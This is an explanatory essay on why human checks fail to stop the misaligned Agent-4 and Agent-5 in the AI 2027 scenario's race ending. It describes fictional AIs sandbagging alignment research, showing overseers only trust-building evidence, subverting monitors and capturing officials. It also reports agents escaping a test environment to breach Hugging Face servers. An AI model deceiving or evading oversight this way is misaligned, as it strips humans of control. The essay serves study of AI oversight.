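# Why Congress, the courts, the press and oversight bodies fail to stop Agent-5 in AI 2027

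## What happens in the race ending, and which checks does it show?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company builds a line of AI systems called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, each of which does more of the work of building the next. In October 2027 the story splits into a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control, and a "race" ending, in which OpenBrain goes on using Agent-4, an AI that its own safety researchers distrust. In the race ending, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Most senior US officials come to depend on Agent-5 for advice, and in 2030 an AI descended from it wipes out humanity.

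Agent-4 and Agent-5 are both misaligned, meaning their goals differ from the ones their developers intended. Misalignment alone need not end in disaster in a country with a free press, a Congress that can summon witnesses, and courts that can halt a company's plans. Each of these could act as a check, which is a person or body outside a decision that can learn of it, judge it, and stop or reverse it. In the race ending, no check stops Agent-5, although several receive the right warning early enough that it could have made a difference.

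### A forecast, and not advice

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published AI 2027 in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, had resigned from OpenAI a year earlier because he thought the company was moving ahead without enough safeguards. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, then first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it more fun to read.

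AI 2027 aims for predictive accuracy and says it is not a "recommendation or exhortation". The team wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They later added the slowdown ending to show what they considered the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They do not endorse many of the choices in either ending.

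They published their actual advice in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan proposes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, and that Kokotajlo wants AI companies to open everything except their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) to outside groups that could check their work. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), called it a wish list, not another prediction.

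When Congress does nothing in the race ending, the authors are guessing what it would do, not claiming that it lacks the power to act or should stand aside. When the story never mentions an institution, the reason is harder to infer. The authors may think it would make no difference, or they may have left it out because the story was already long. AI 2027 also warns that the authors' uncertainty keeps growing in October 2027, because from then on they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Most of the checks drop out of the story after that point, so the authors have the least confidence in the events most relevant to this section.

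When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human programmers was 2030. They have since moved their dates both earlier and later, and in January 2026 they wrote in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about the changes contained substantial errors.

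A month later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. They measured progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and raised that figure to about 75% in July. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, had been late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

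The largest jump came on November 10, 2026. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. The term means roughly an AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The scenario reaches the same milestone in August 2027. If the new forecast holds, the scenario's timing is about right after all, and the Congress elected in November 2026 would have to act.

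### From the warning to the extinction

By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times the speed of human thought, so each copy does about a year's worth of thinking every week. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity. In an internal memo, the safety researchers present signs that Agent-4 is working against them and ask the company to suspend it until they can run more tests. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind.

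In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the public learns that Agent-4 exists and reacts with a backlash. The White House, already nervous about how fast AI is moving and how powerful OpenBrain has become, expands its contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee hears the researchers out and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the underlying problem in place.

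Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November, having designed it with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. After some debate, OpenBrain puts 400,000 copies of Agent-5 to work internally. Agent-5 knows which evidence would make the Oversight Committee call a halt and which would make it more trusting, and it ensures that the committee sees only evidence that builds trust. OpenBrain gives it more autonomy. China is now three months behind and frightened by its own experts' case that AIs may be misaligned. It offers large concessions for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President against stopping while they are winning, and he agrees.

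In December the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. Almost all of them talk to it for hours every day. Within a few months it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and the prospect of losing it feels to them something like losing their laptop and their best friend together. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt an open coup by now, but people could probably still shut it down, so it prefers to work through the existing political system and mostly follows the rules.

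AI 2027 places the loss of control in December 2027, which it describes as probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future. An observer would see no turning point that month. The economy is booming, politics has become friendlier, and every phone has wonderful new apps. US institutions have had at most three months since the leak to act.

By mid-2028 Agent-5 has nearly complete autonomy. It still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and it has entirely subverted the system meant to monitor it. OpenBrain releases it to the public. Later that year Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace between their two countries.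 The deal centers on a shared successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve both peoples but which serves the two AIs. Agent-5 is therefore no longer running when Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and uses drones to kill the survivors.

The killing comes about two and a half years after the loss of control, and life gets better for most people during nearly all of that time. Medicine advances, governments are generous to people who lose their jobs, and people grow more confident with each week that passes without AI treachery. A check that acted only after visible harm would not have acted until 2030.

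### What a check needs

A check needs four things to stop a decision: enough information about the decision to see what is wrong with it, the legal or practical authority to stop it, the willingness to use that authority, and enough time to act before the decision becomes irreversible. A check fails if any one of these is missing, so anyone who wants to defeat it only has to take away whichever is easiest to remove.

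In the months before the leak, outsiders knew little about the models OpenBrain was using internally. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the British government's AI safety institute before deploying them. It then defined deployment as release to the outside world, so the institute learned nothing about the models in use inside the company. British officials may well have been willing to object, but they didn't know there was anything to object to. Within the United States, only OpenBrain insiders and a few dozen government officials knew the full extent of Agent-2's capabilities. When OpenBrain's staff had to obtain security clearances in May 2027, some people sympathetic to AI safety lost their jobs over fears that they might become whistleblowers. This removed another way for outsiders to find out.

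*AI 2027* describes the executive branch, as early as February 2027, as "basically the only actor that can stop" OpenBrain. That is debatable, since Congress can legislate and a court can issue an injunction, but it helps explain why nearly every other body that objects to Agent-4 tries to influence the White House or the committee that the White House helped create. In July, OpenBrain's American competitors see that they are falling behind and press for immediate regulation to slow it down. They fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support.

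The President fails as a check because he is unwilling to act. In November he knows that China wants a pause, and he has the power to negotiate one, but he declines because he thinks America is winning.

Of the things oversight needs, time is the one AI affects most. By October Agent-4 is working at 60 times human speed, so thirty days of deliberation in Congress or on a committee give each copy nearly five years of thinking. By mid-2028 a century has passed inside the Agent-5 collective in six months, a ratio of about 200 to one. These numbers overstate the handicap somewhat, because switching off a data center takes no longer when the AI inside it thinks quickly. In August 2027 government and company officials agreed to have an emergency shutdown system for data centers where anything suspicious turned up. The speed difference hurts the slower part of oversight, in which people gather evidence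 and argue about what it means.

### Which checks appear, and how each drops out

A check can drop out of the story in four ways. An omitted check never appears in it. A bypassed check is one that the people in charge act around. A captured check still exists and may keep all its powers, but the AI or its human allies have won it over. A discredited check keeps objecting after people have stopped believing it. The table applies these labels to the main text of the race ending and to the months leading up to it.

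| Check | Last move against the AI | When | How it drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's safety staff | Send more urgent memos about Agent-4 after losing the vote | October 2027 | Bypassed: the company ignores the memos |
| The press | The New York Times reports the leaked memo | October 2027 | Captured, at the latest by early 2030 |
| Congress | Sends subpoenas to officials, executives and safety researchers | October 2027 | Captured: its most powerful members use Agent-5 from December |
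| Oversight Committee | Hears the case for stopping Agent-4, then votes against it | October 2027 | Captured: from November Agent-5 manages the evidence it sees |
| Courts | None | Never | Omitted |
| The public | Mostly supports negotiating with China | November 2027 | Bypassed by the President, then captured as life improves in 2028 |
| Allied governments | Hold summits and demand a pause | October 2027 | Bypassed |
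| Outside critics and the AI safety community | Warn that Agent-5 is gathering power | December 2027, some of them into 2028 | Discredited |

The evidence for some of these entries is stronger than for others. AI 2027 shows the Oversight Committee succumbing step by step, but for Congress and the press it mostly gives the end state. By 2029 the political institutions are "too thoroughly captured" for people to resist, and in early 2030 Consensus-1 benefits from the total capture of government and media. Readers have to infer from a few hints how Congress went from sending out subpoenas in October to being so docile. The main hint is that its leading members had begun spending hours a day with Agent-5. AI 2027 explains even less about the press. People in the media can use software and smaller AIs that Agent-5 designed, and no journalist appears again.

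No court, judge or lawsuit appears in the main text of the race ending or in the shared part of the story that leads up to it. The slowdown ending mentions courts once. In the spring of 2028, its Oversight Committee has an AI that could be the world's best campaign adviser, and it decides to give both major parties the same access. It does so partly because of an implicit threat of whistleblowing and the expectation that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if the committee picked the next president. AI 2027 evidently treats courts as a force that powerful people take into account even when no judge acts, which makes it harder to read their absence from the race ending as a considered judgment that courts are useless.

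The race ending also omits or barely mentions other checks. The slowdown ending follows the 2028 presidential election from the primaries to the result, with AI as the main issue in the spring, but the race ending covers the same year without mentioning the election. AI 2027 mentions OpenBrain's board of directors only to explain that the company's human staff now relate to its AIs roughly as the board relates to the company. The only regulatory agency named in the race ending is the Food and Drug Administration, which is approving medicines. Since nobody disputes that the United States will hold a presidential election in 2028, at least some of these gaps must be omissions from the story rather than part of the forecast.

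People do much of the bypassing in the table. OpenBrain's managers ignore the safety team's memos, and well before Agent-5 existed, American officials had kept allied governments quiet with glimpses of obsolete models. When Agent-5 is new and few people outside the company have used it, the President turns down the treaty that most of the public supports. Capture, by contrast, depends on an AI that gives excellent advice for its own reasons. Even so, AI 2027 maintains that its story would be plausible if Agent-5 were only as skilled as a typical corporate lobbyist.

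### The month in which the checks work

Ordinary institutions work fairly well in October 2027. One person leaks information that OpenBrain had kept within a small circle, and it reaches the front pages. The tech industry and the intelligence agencies give their usual answer that America has to win the arms race, but Congress doesn't accept it. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders publicly accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI, and India, Israel, Russia and China join their demand for a pause. OpenBrain's employees have some power too, since the White House considers replacing the company's chief executive with someone it trusts but backs off when they protest.

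As a result, the safety team's argument, which interested company leaders in September but led to no action, now gets a hearing before a committee that includes government officials and can order a halt. For a short time, this committee has all the information the safety team can give it, along with the authority and time to act, but a narrow majority is unwilling to do so. In the slowdown ending, the same ten people see the same evidence and vote 6–4 the other way, which AI 2027 attributes to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears. In the scenario, then, the press and the public can tip the decision, but in the race ending their strong pressure is not quite enough.

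After the vote, nearly all of these checks drop out of the story. The main text leaves out what became of the subpoenas, whether any executive testified, whether the New York Times ran a second story, and what came of the allied governments' summits. The most likely explanation is that outsiders believed someone had dealt with the problem. The White House had announced that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government had now established much-needed oversight, and OpenBrain was publicizing its additional safety measures. Agent-4 had also become more careful. A legislator or an editor in November 2027 would have seen a scandal, a new committee and then no further bad news, which is also what they would have seen if the reform had worked. Inside OpenBrain, however, weaker AIs were still flagging some of Agent-4's statements as suspicious, and the safety team was still writing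 memos.

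## Why can the lab's own safety staff not stop it?

The safety staff writing those memos were right about Agent-4, and they knew it before anyone else. They had access to the model, and in September 2027 company leaders were willing to listen. But they couldn't prove their case, and they had no power to act without proof.

### What the staff found

The first clue comes from Agent-3, the older model that OpenBrain uses to test Agent-4. Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 while they work. Noise normally makes an AI somewhat worse at its task. Agent-4 instead gets better at some alignment tasks (research on giving AIs the goals their developers intend), though not at most other tasks. The staff suspect that Agent-4 was deliberately doing the alignment tasks slightly badly, and that the noise disrupted the sabotage more than it disrupted the work.

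*AI 2027* tells its readers that the staff are correct. Agent-4 holds back only on the small part of alignment research that might solve the problem or expose its plans, which would explain why the improvement is so patchy. But OpenBrain's researchers are used to AIs behaving strangely. Some prompts work better than others for reasons they never discover, and a better score on a few tasks could be another such quirk.

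The second clue comes from probes, which are small programs that learn from many examples of bad behavior to recognize the internal activity that goes with it, a little like an EEG scan of a human brain. The probes indicate that copies of Agent-4 are often thinking about deception and AI takeover. An AI that does alignment research has good reasons to think about deception, so the most worrying alarms are the ones during unrelated work. The probes also give false alarms, and OpenBrain can't tell how many. With 300,000 copies running, even a very accurate probe would often go off by mistake.

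The staff's third finding comes from model organisms, AIs they deliberately make misaligned to test OpenBrain's safety techniques. These AIs stay misaligned through training, and the staff conclude that they could not tell if the same had happened to a real model. This makes Agent-4's good behavior in tests much less reassuring, though it is not evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 can also recognize many of the tests, because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work.

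Circumstantial evidence can still add up. Suppose an executive starts with a one-in-ten suspicion that Agent-4 is plotting (odds of 1 to 9), and thinks the noise result and the probe alarms are each three times as likely if it is plotting as if it isn't. If the two clues are independent, the odds rise to 9 to 9, an even chance. If a single harmless quirk could explain both, they count as one clue, and the odds rise only to 3 to 9, or one chance in four. Even that is alarming, because Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity. These numbers are invented, but they show how two reasonable people could accept the same results and disagree about how likely it is that Agent-4 is plotting.

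### Why the worriers have to prove it

By April 2027, when the model in question was still Agent-3, OpenBrain had settled on its response to safety concerns. The company's reasoning in *AI 2027* is that it has a team looking into them, its methods seem to work in practice, and "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers to justify their naysaying". There was no specific evidence at the time that any model was plotting. By September there is some, but the company still expects the worriers to prove their case.

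One reason is that the downside of stopping is much easier to see than the downside of continuing. The memo's supporters want to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain would probably lose its narrow lead over DeepCent as a result. Some of the company's researchers also think that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 couldn't do much harm in secure data centers with Agent-3 checking its work. The second argument is the weakest part of their case, since Agent-4 is much smarter than Agent-3 and handles the security itself.

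The leaders have some reason to want proof before they pause Agent-4. A company that suspended its best model after every strange test result would get very little done, and a pause by OpenBrain alone would not make DeepCent's AI safer. But the staff can't easily get that proof while Agent-4 is still running and its copies can coordinate their answers.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gets that proof only after the vote goes the other way. It cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. The researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but they contradict one another when pressed for details. The researchers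 conclude that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries to use in making the next AI loyal to itself. According to *AI 2027*, this is enough evidence to shut it down.

The whole investigation seems to take only a few weeks. This ending is meant to show humans staying in control, so the investigation's success is not surprising, and a real one might find nothing clear. Still, the proof already existed in October, and the staff could only look for it properly once someone had agreed to slow down.

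In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027, a company does respond to its safety team. The team at NeuroMorph finds that the company's AI still cheats on its tasks and has mostly just become harder to catch. NeuroMorph's leaders respond by raising safety's share of computing power from 4% to 9%. They can do this without giving up their best model, whereas OpenBrain's staff are asking their leaders to give up theirs in the middle of a close race. The size of that request may have hurt the memo's chances as much as the quality of its evidence did.

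### What the staff have lost by then

By the time the staff write their memo, OpenBrain has removed some of the people most likely to support it. During the security clearances of May 2027, it sidelined or fired AI safety sympathizers because it feared they might become whistleblowers, and some of its competitors took similar measures. In August the government wiretaps employees to protect OpenBrain's secrets. The wiretaps catch a Chinese spy, and presumably also make the remaining staff more careful about who they talk to.

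The purge doesn't prevent the October leak, since one person is enough to pass a memo to a newspaper. It probably does more damage inside the company, where a few dozen more sympathetic colleagues might have made the worried staff look less like a fringe, or might have refused to work on Agent-4's successor. AI 2027 doesn't say how many people lost their jobs, so it's hard to know how much difference they would have made.

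The staff who remain can advise the company's leaders but can't overrule them. No rule at OpenBrain requires the safety team's approval before the company uses a model internally. After the October vote, the worriers have "no recourse but to cross their fingers" and hope they were wrong. The company's quick fixes have also weakened their case by removing the warning signs that made up most of their evidence.

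The safety staff keep writing memos, but each one joins a giant pile of warnings that the company is already ignoring. An executive has no quick way to tell which warnings matter, and Agent-4 is best able to explain the technical details. When the safety staff ask Agent-4 to explain claims that weaker AIs have flagged, it gives them needlessly confusing answers.

Automation weakens the staff without any manager planning it. By April, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. The AIs produce so much text that humans can read only a small fraction of it, so other AIs do most of the monitoring. Fewer people see the work closely enough to notice a problem, and those who notice one have less leverage. In June, OpenBrain's research would still slow by half if all its human researchers went on strike. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, so a strike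 would presumably slow the research much less.

The employees still have some influence, though, as their successful protests over the chief executive show. AI 2027 doesn't consider what would have happened if they had protested against Agent-4. Most of them may not have shared the safety team's fears, or they may have trusted the new committee to deal with the problem.

### Safety staff in 2026

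Real companies have had similar conflicts, though so far with less at stake. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an outside evaluation group, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

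Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides for the Associated Press. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust, denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also warned in the letter that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings was discouraging other employees from disagreeing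 openly.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. OpenAI says it fired these three for something they had done, whereas OpenBrain fires people pre-emptively. Unlike the employees OpenBrain dismisses, the three could also put their case to the public straight away. But safety researchers who work with outsiders have to handle sensitive information all the time, and their employer decides what counts as a violation. Even a company acting in good faith can therefore make its staff afraid to talk to the people who are supposed to check its work.

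Companies can also weaken a safety team by reorganizing it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety. In a clearer, earlier case, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. TNW also reported that the company disbanded the successor team in February 2026, after 16 months. These cases show that such teams exist only as long as management wants them to, but they don't prove that OpenAI ignores its safety staff. In September it shelved a model that had done poorly in alignment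 tests.

At these companies, the worry has reached much more senior people than it does at OpenBrain. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The Washington think tank IFP counted more than 1,300 employees who signed.

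The statement makes a modest request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that it does not call for a stop or a pause. IFP noted that it also gives no detailed case for its claims that full automation of AI research is close and would be dangerous. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous in a copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may simply value their privacy, but it is striking that nearly a quarter withheld their names from a statement that some of their own bosses had signed.

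Six weeks later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. At OpenBrain only the safety team talks like this. But even if a lab's leaders agree, they still have their main reason for continuing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry in which many people think a slowdown may soon be necessary but no company can risk going first. This is why the employees addressed their statement to Washington.

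They also have more bargaining power than OpenBrain's staff, because their employers still need them. IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, and a simple METR forecast that 99% of research tasks will be automated in 2032. Employees who want to make their cooperation depend on safety conditions will be in a better position to do so before that happens.

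### What the law protects

OpenBrain is in San Francisco, so its employees would come under SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed in September 2025. Whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal conduct. Such laws would do little for the memo's authors, because building a misaligned AI by accident is not a crime. SB 53 goes further for employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. It bars a company from retaliating against them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, not proof.

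The memo might well qualify for whistleblower protection under SB 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI that evades its developer's control. But the employee must be worried about a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that this threshold is hard to judge, which may discourage people from coming forward. An odd noise result and some probe alarms would make a reasonable person worry, but a company's lawyers could argue that they don't point to any specific danger.

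Another part of the law, which fits the memo more closely, requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* includes among these incidents cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if no one has been hurt. If OpenBrain failed to report it, the company would be breaking the law, and any employee with reasonable cause to believe so could safely report the violation. But the staff only suspect deception and haven't yet caught Agent-4 in a clear lie.

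SB 53 also prohibits large companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. After the vote, OpenBrain wrongly tells the public that its new measures are making its AI more trustworthy. However, a California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators narrowed the rule to exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and OpenBrain's leaders have convinced themselves that the fixes worked. The same amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also ended public disclosure of risk assessments for models that companies use only internally, as OpenBrain uses Agent-4. The state receives confidential summaries instead.

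An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to intervene. The state can impose a fine of at most $10,000 per violation, which is too small to matter to OpenBrain. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the protections look inadequate as written, but that California could interpret them in a way that makes them work.

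Federal law offers less protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report that a company is failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law, so it could cover a concern like the one in the memo. But IFP was still recommending in August 2026 or later that Congress pass whistleblower protections for AI, which suggests that the bill had not passed.

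The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report a reasonable suspicion, even if they can't prove it. It also covers contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press. But they must suspect a breach of EU law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could argue that a company had failed to do this. It's much less clear that this argument would work for an employee in San Francisco reporting on a model that has never left the company's own data centers.

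SB 53 also limits who can receive a protected report. The text on FindLaw lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list, so the law might not have helped Korbak even if his account is right. An OpenBrain employee who took the memo to the attorney general would have had legal protection, but LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. The whistleblower who went to the New York Times got the White House to act within weeks, but SB 53 would not have protected that disclosure because newspapers are not on the list either.

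## Why does the press expose Agent-4 but not Agent-5?

OpenBrain's whistleblower made the riskier choice by going to a newspaper, and it worked better than anything the safety team had tried inside the company. In the race ending, no reporter publishes anything that threatens the AI after that.

### What the first story achieves

In *AI 2027*, the New York Times runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". Besides the safety team's suspicions, the article cites tests showing that Agent-4 is extraordinarily good at designing biological weapons and at persuading people, and that it could do most white-collar jobs. This gives almost every reader something to object to. Legislators who want to stop AI cite lost jobs, misalignment or dangerous capabilities, and they don't have to agree on which is worst. The public was already hostile. In July, 25% of Americans approved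 of OpenBrain and 60% disapproved. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots then help spread the anger.

Within the month, Congress is sending subpoenas, allied governments are protesting, and the White House has set up the Oversight Committee. Only the committee has direct power over Agent-4, and the article is only partly responsible for its creation, because the White House was already nervous and might have created a similar body anyway. The clearest effect of the leak is that the safety team's argument reaches people who have to vote on it.

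Once the committee has voted to continue, a reporter who wants to return to the subject would have to show that the new oversight had failed. That is harder than showing that insiders were worried, which was all the first article had to do.

### Who could have been the second source?

AI 2027 doesn't explain why nobody leaks again. The safety staff are still suspicious after the vote, and any of them could call the same reporter. OpenBrain's purge and the government's wiretaps make that dangerous, but they didn't prevent the first leak. The staff may have had less to tell a reporter. OpenBrain's quick fixes had removed the warning signs, and a memo repeating an argument the committee had already rejected would have little news value.

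From November, human sources know even less. Reporters seldom get a whole secret from one person. *Anatomy of a Secret* (Greenway, 2012), a history of how the New York Times came to publish its story on warrantless wiretapping, quotes Robert Kaiser, a former managing editor of the Washington Post, who compared this kind of reporting to building with Lego bricks because many sources know "just a sliver" of the story. That story, *Bush Lets U.S. Spy on Callers Without Courts* (Risen and Lichtblau, 2005), relied on nearly a dozen current and former officials. The program needed intelligence staff and government lawyers to run it, and some people who knew about it thought it was illegal.

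Agent-5 doesn't need help from anyone who understands its plan, so no lawyer or technician learns part of it and becomes troubled enough to tell a reporter. Its copies share a memory and a goal. The AIs that monitor it are either too weak to follow what it does or already on its side, and it designed much of the monitoring system itself. Even a genuine document leaked from OpenBrain in December would probably be reassuring, because Agent-5 controls the evidence that people inside the company see.

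But Agent-5's lobbying leaves human witnesses. It tells officials what a particular senator wants and suggests a trade. Its advice arguably plays down the case for actions that would hurt its interests. Two officials who compared their conversations with it might have noticed that it was steering them both. A few people make this accusation in December, but the public dismisses them as conspiracy theorists because their evidence is circumstantial. To get stronger evidence, a reporter would need records of private conversations from officials who dread losing their adviser.

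The Chinese experts who had alarmed their own government were another possible source. If they had published their case, Western reporters would have had evidence outside OpenBrain's control. AI 2027 doesn't mention anyone trying this. American readers would have had good reason to doubt the case, since China was losing the race and badly wanted a pause.

### What a calm year proves

The critics' main problem is that nothing bad happens. By December 2027 people remember earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, massive disinformation and stock market crashes. None of these came true, so people dismiss the new warnings as more false alarms, and by mid-2028 they are mocking the AI safety community.

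A calm year is some evidence that an AI is safe, but only limited evidence. Suppose someone thinks Agent-5 has a 70% chance of being aligned, a 20% chance of being misaligned but patient, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and impulsive. An impulsive AI would certainly do something alarming within a year, but both an aligned AI and a patient misaligned one would behave well.

| Hypothesis | Starting belief | Chance of a calm year | After one calm year | After two calm years |
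|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 70% | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| Misaligned but patient | 20% | 100% | 22% | 22% |
| Misaligned and impulsive | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The calm year rules out the impulsive AI and leaves the other two possibilities in the same proportion as before, 7 to 2. The chance of misalignment therefore falls from 30% to about 22%. A second calm year doesn't lower it further, because a patient AI was as likely as an aligned one to produce a calm year.

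As its trust grows with every uneventful week, the public mistakenly keeps lowering its estimate of the chance of misalignment. The first calm year cut the odds of misalignment by a third, from 3:7 to 2:7, or about 22%. Everything people saw after that year fitted both remaining possibilities equally well, so it gave them no reason to lower the odds further. Someone who still cut the odds by another third for each further calm year would put the chance of misalignment at only 11% after three years.

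The assumption that an impulsive AI always acts within a year is too simple, but relaxing it changes little. If such an AI had only an even chance of acting each year, the first calm year would lower the total to 26%, and later calm years would lower it toward 22%, but never below.

People's initial estimates of the risk matter much more. Someone who initially put the chance of a patient, misaligned AI at one in a thousand could reasonably relax after a calm year. The critics can't treat the calm as proof that the AI is plotting either, since a year with an aligned AI would also be calm.

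People are also right to trust forecasters less after they get things wrong. But the alarms that the public remembers were mostly about what people might do with AI, so they are little evidence of whether an AI is biding its time. Some of those alarms were also correct. In July 2027 an outside evaluator retrained Agent-3-mini, OpenBrain's public model, on biological weapons data and found that it gave amateurs frighteningly good instructions. The danger depended on terrorists getting hold of the model's weights, which doesn't happen in the story. The evaluator could therefore have been right about the model even though the disaster people remember being warned about never came.

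Only a different kind of evidence could distinguish an aligned AI from a misaligned one that is waiting to act, such as the questioning of isolated copies that exposes Agent-4 in the slowdown ending. Reporters can't run that test. They also work mainly from events, and an AI that is waiting gives them none to report. They would struggle to persuade an editor to run a story like "Chance of misalignment still 22%", however important it was.

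### How long real disclosures took

The scenario's first news story appears about a month after the memo. Three famous disclosures of American government secrets took much longer. The first was the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on it, gave to the New York Times. The second was the story about a wiretapping program that President George W. Bush authorized after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the third, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists files on the agency's surveillance, including its mass collection of Americans' phone records.

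| Disclosure | From secret to story | From story to remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers | About two and a half years, from the history's completion in January 1969 to June 1971 | No direct remedy; US troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973 |
| Warrantless wiretapping | About four years, from late 2001 to December 2005 | 13 months until the government returned to seeking warrants; two and a half years until Congress changed the law |
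| Snowden files (phone records) | Nearly 12 years, from late 2001 to June 2013 | Two years, until Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection in June 2015 |
| Agent-4 memo (fictional) | About a month | Weeks, until a new committee takes up the question and votes to continue |

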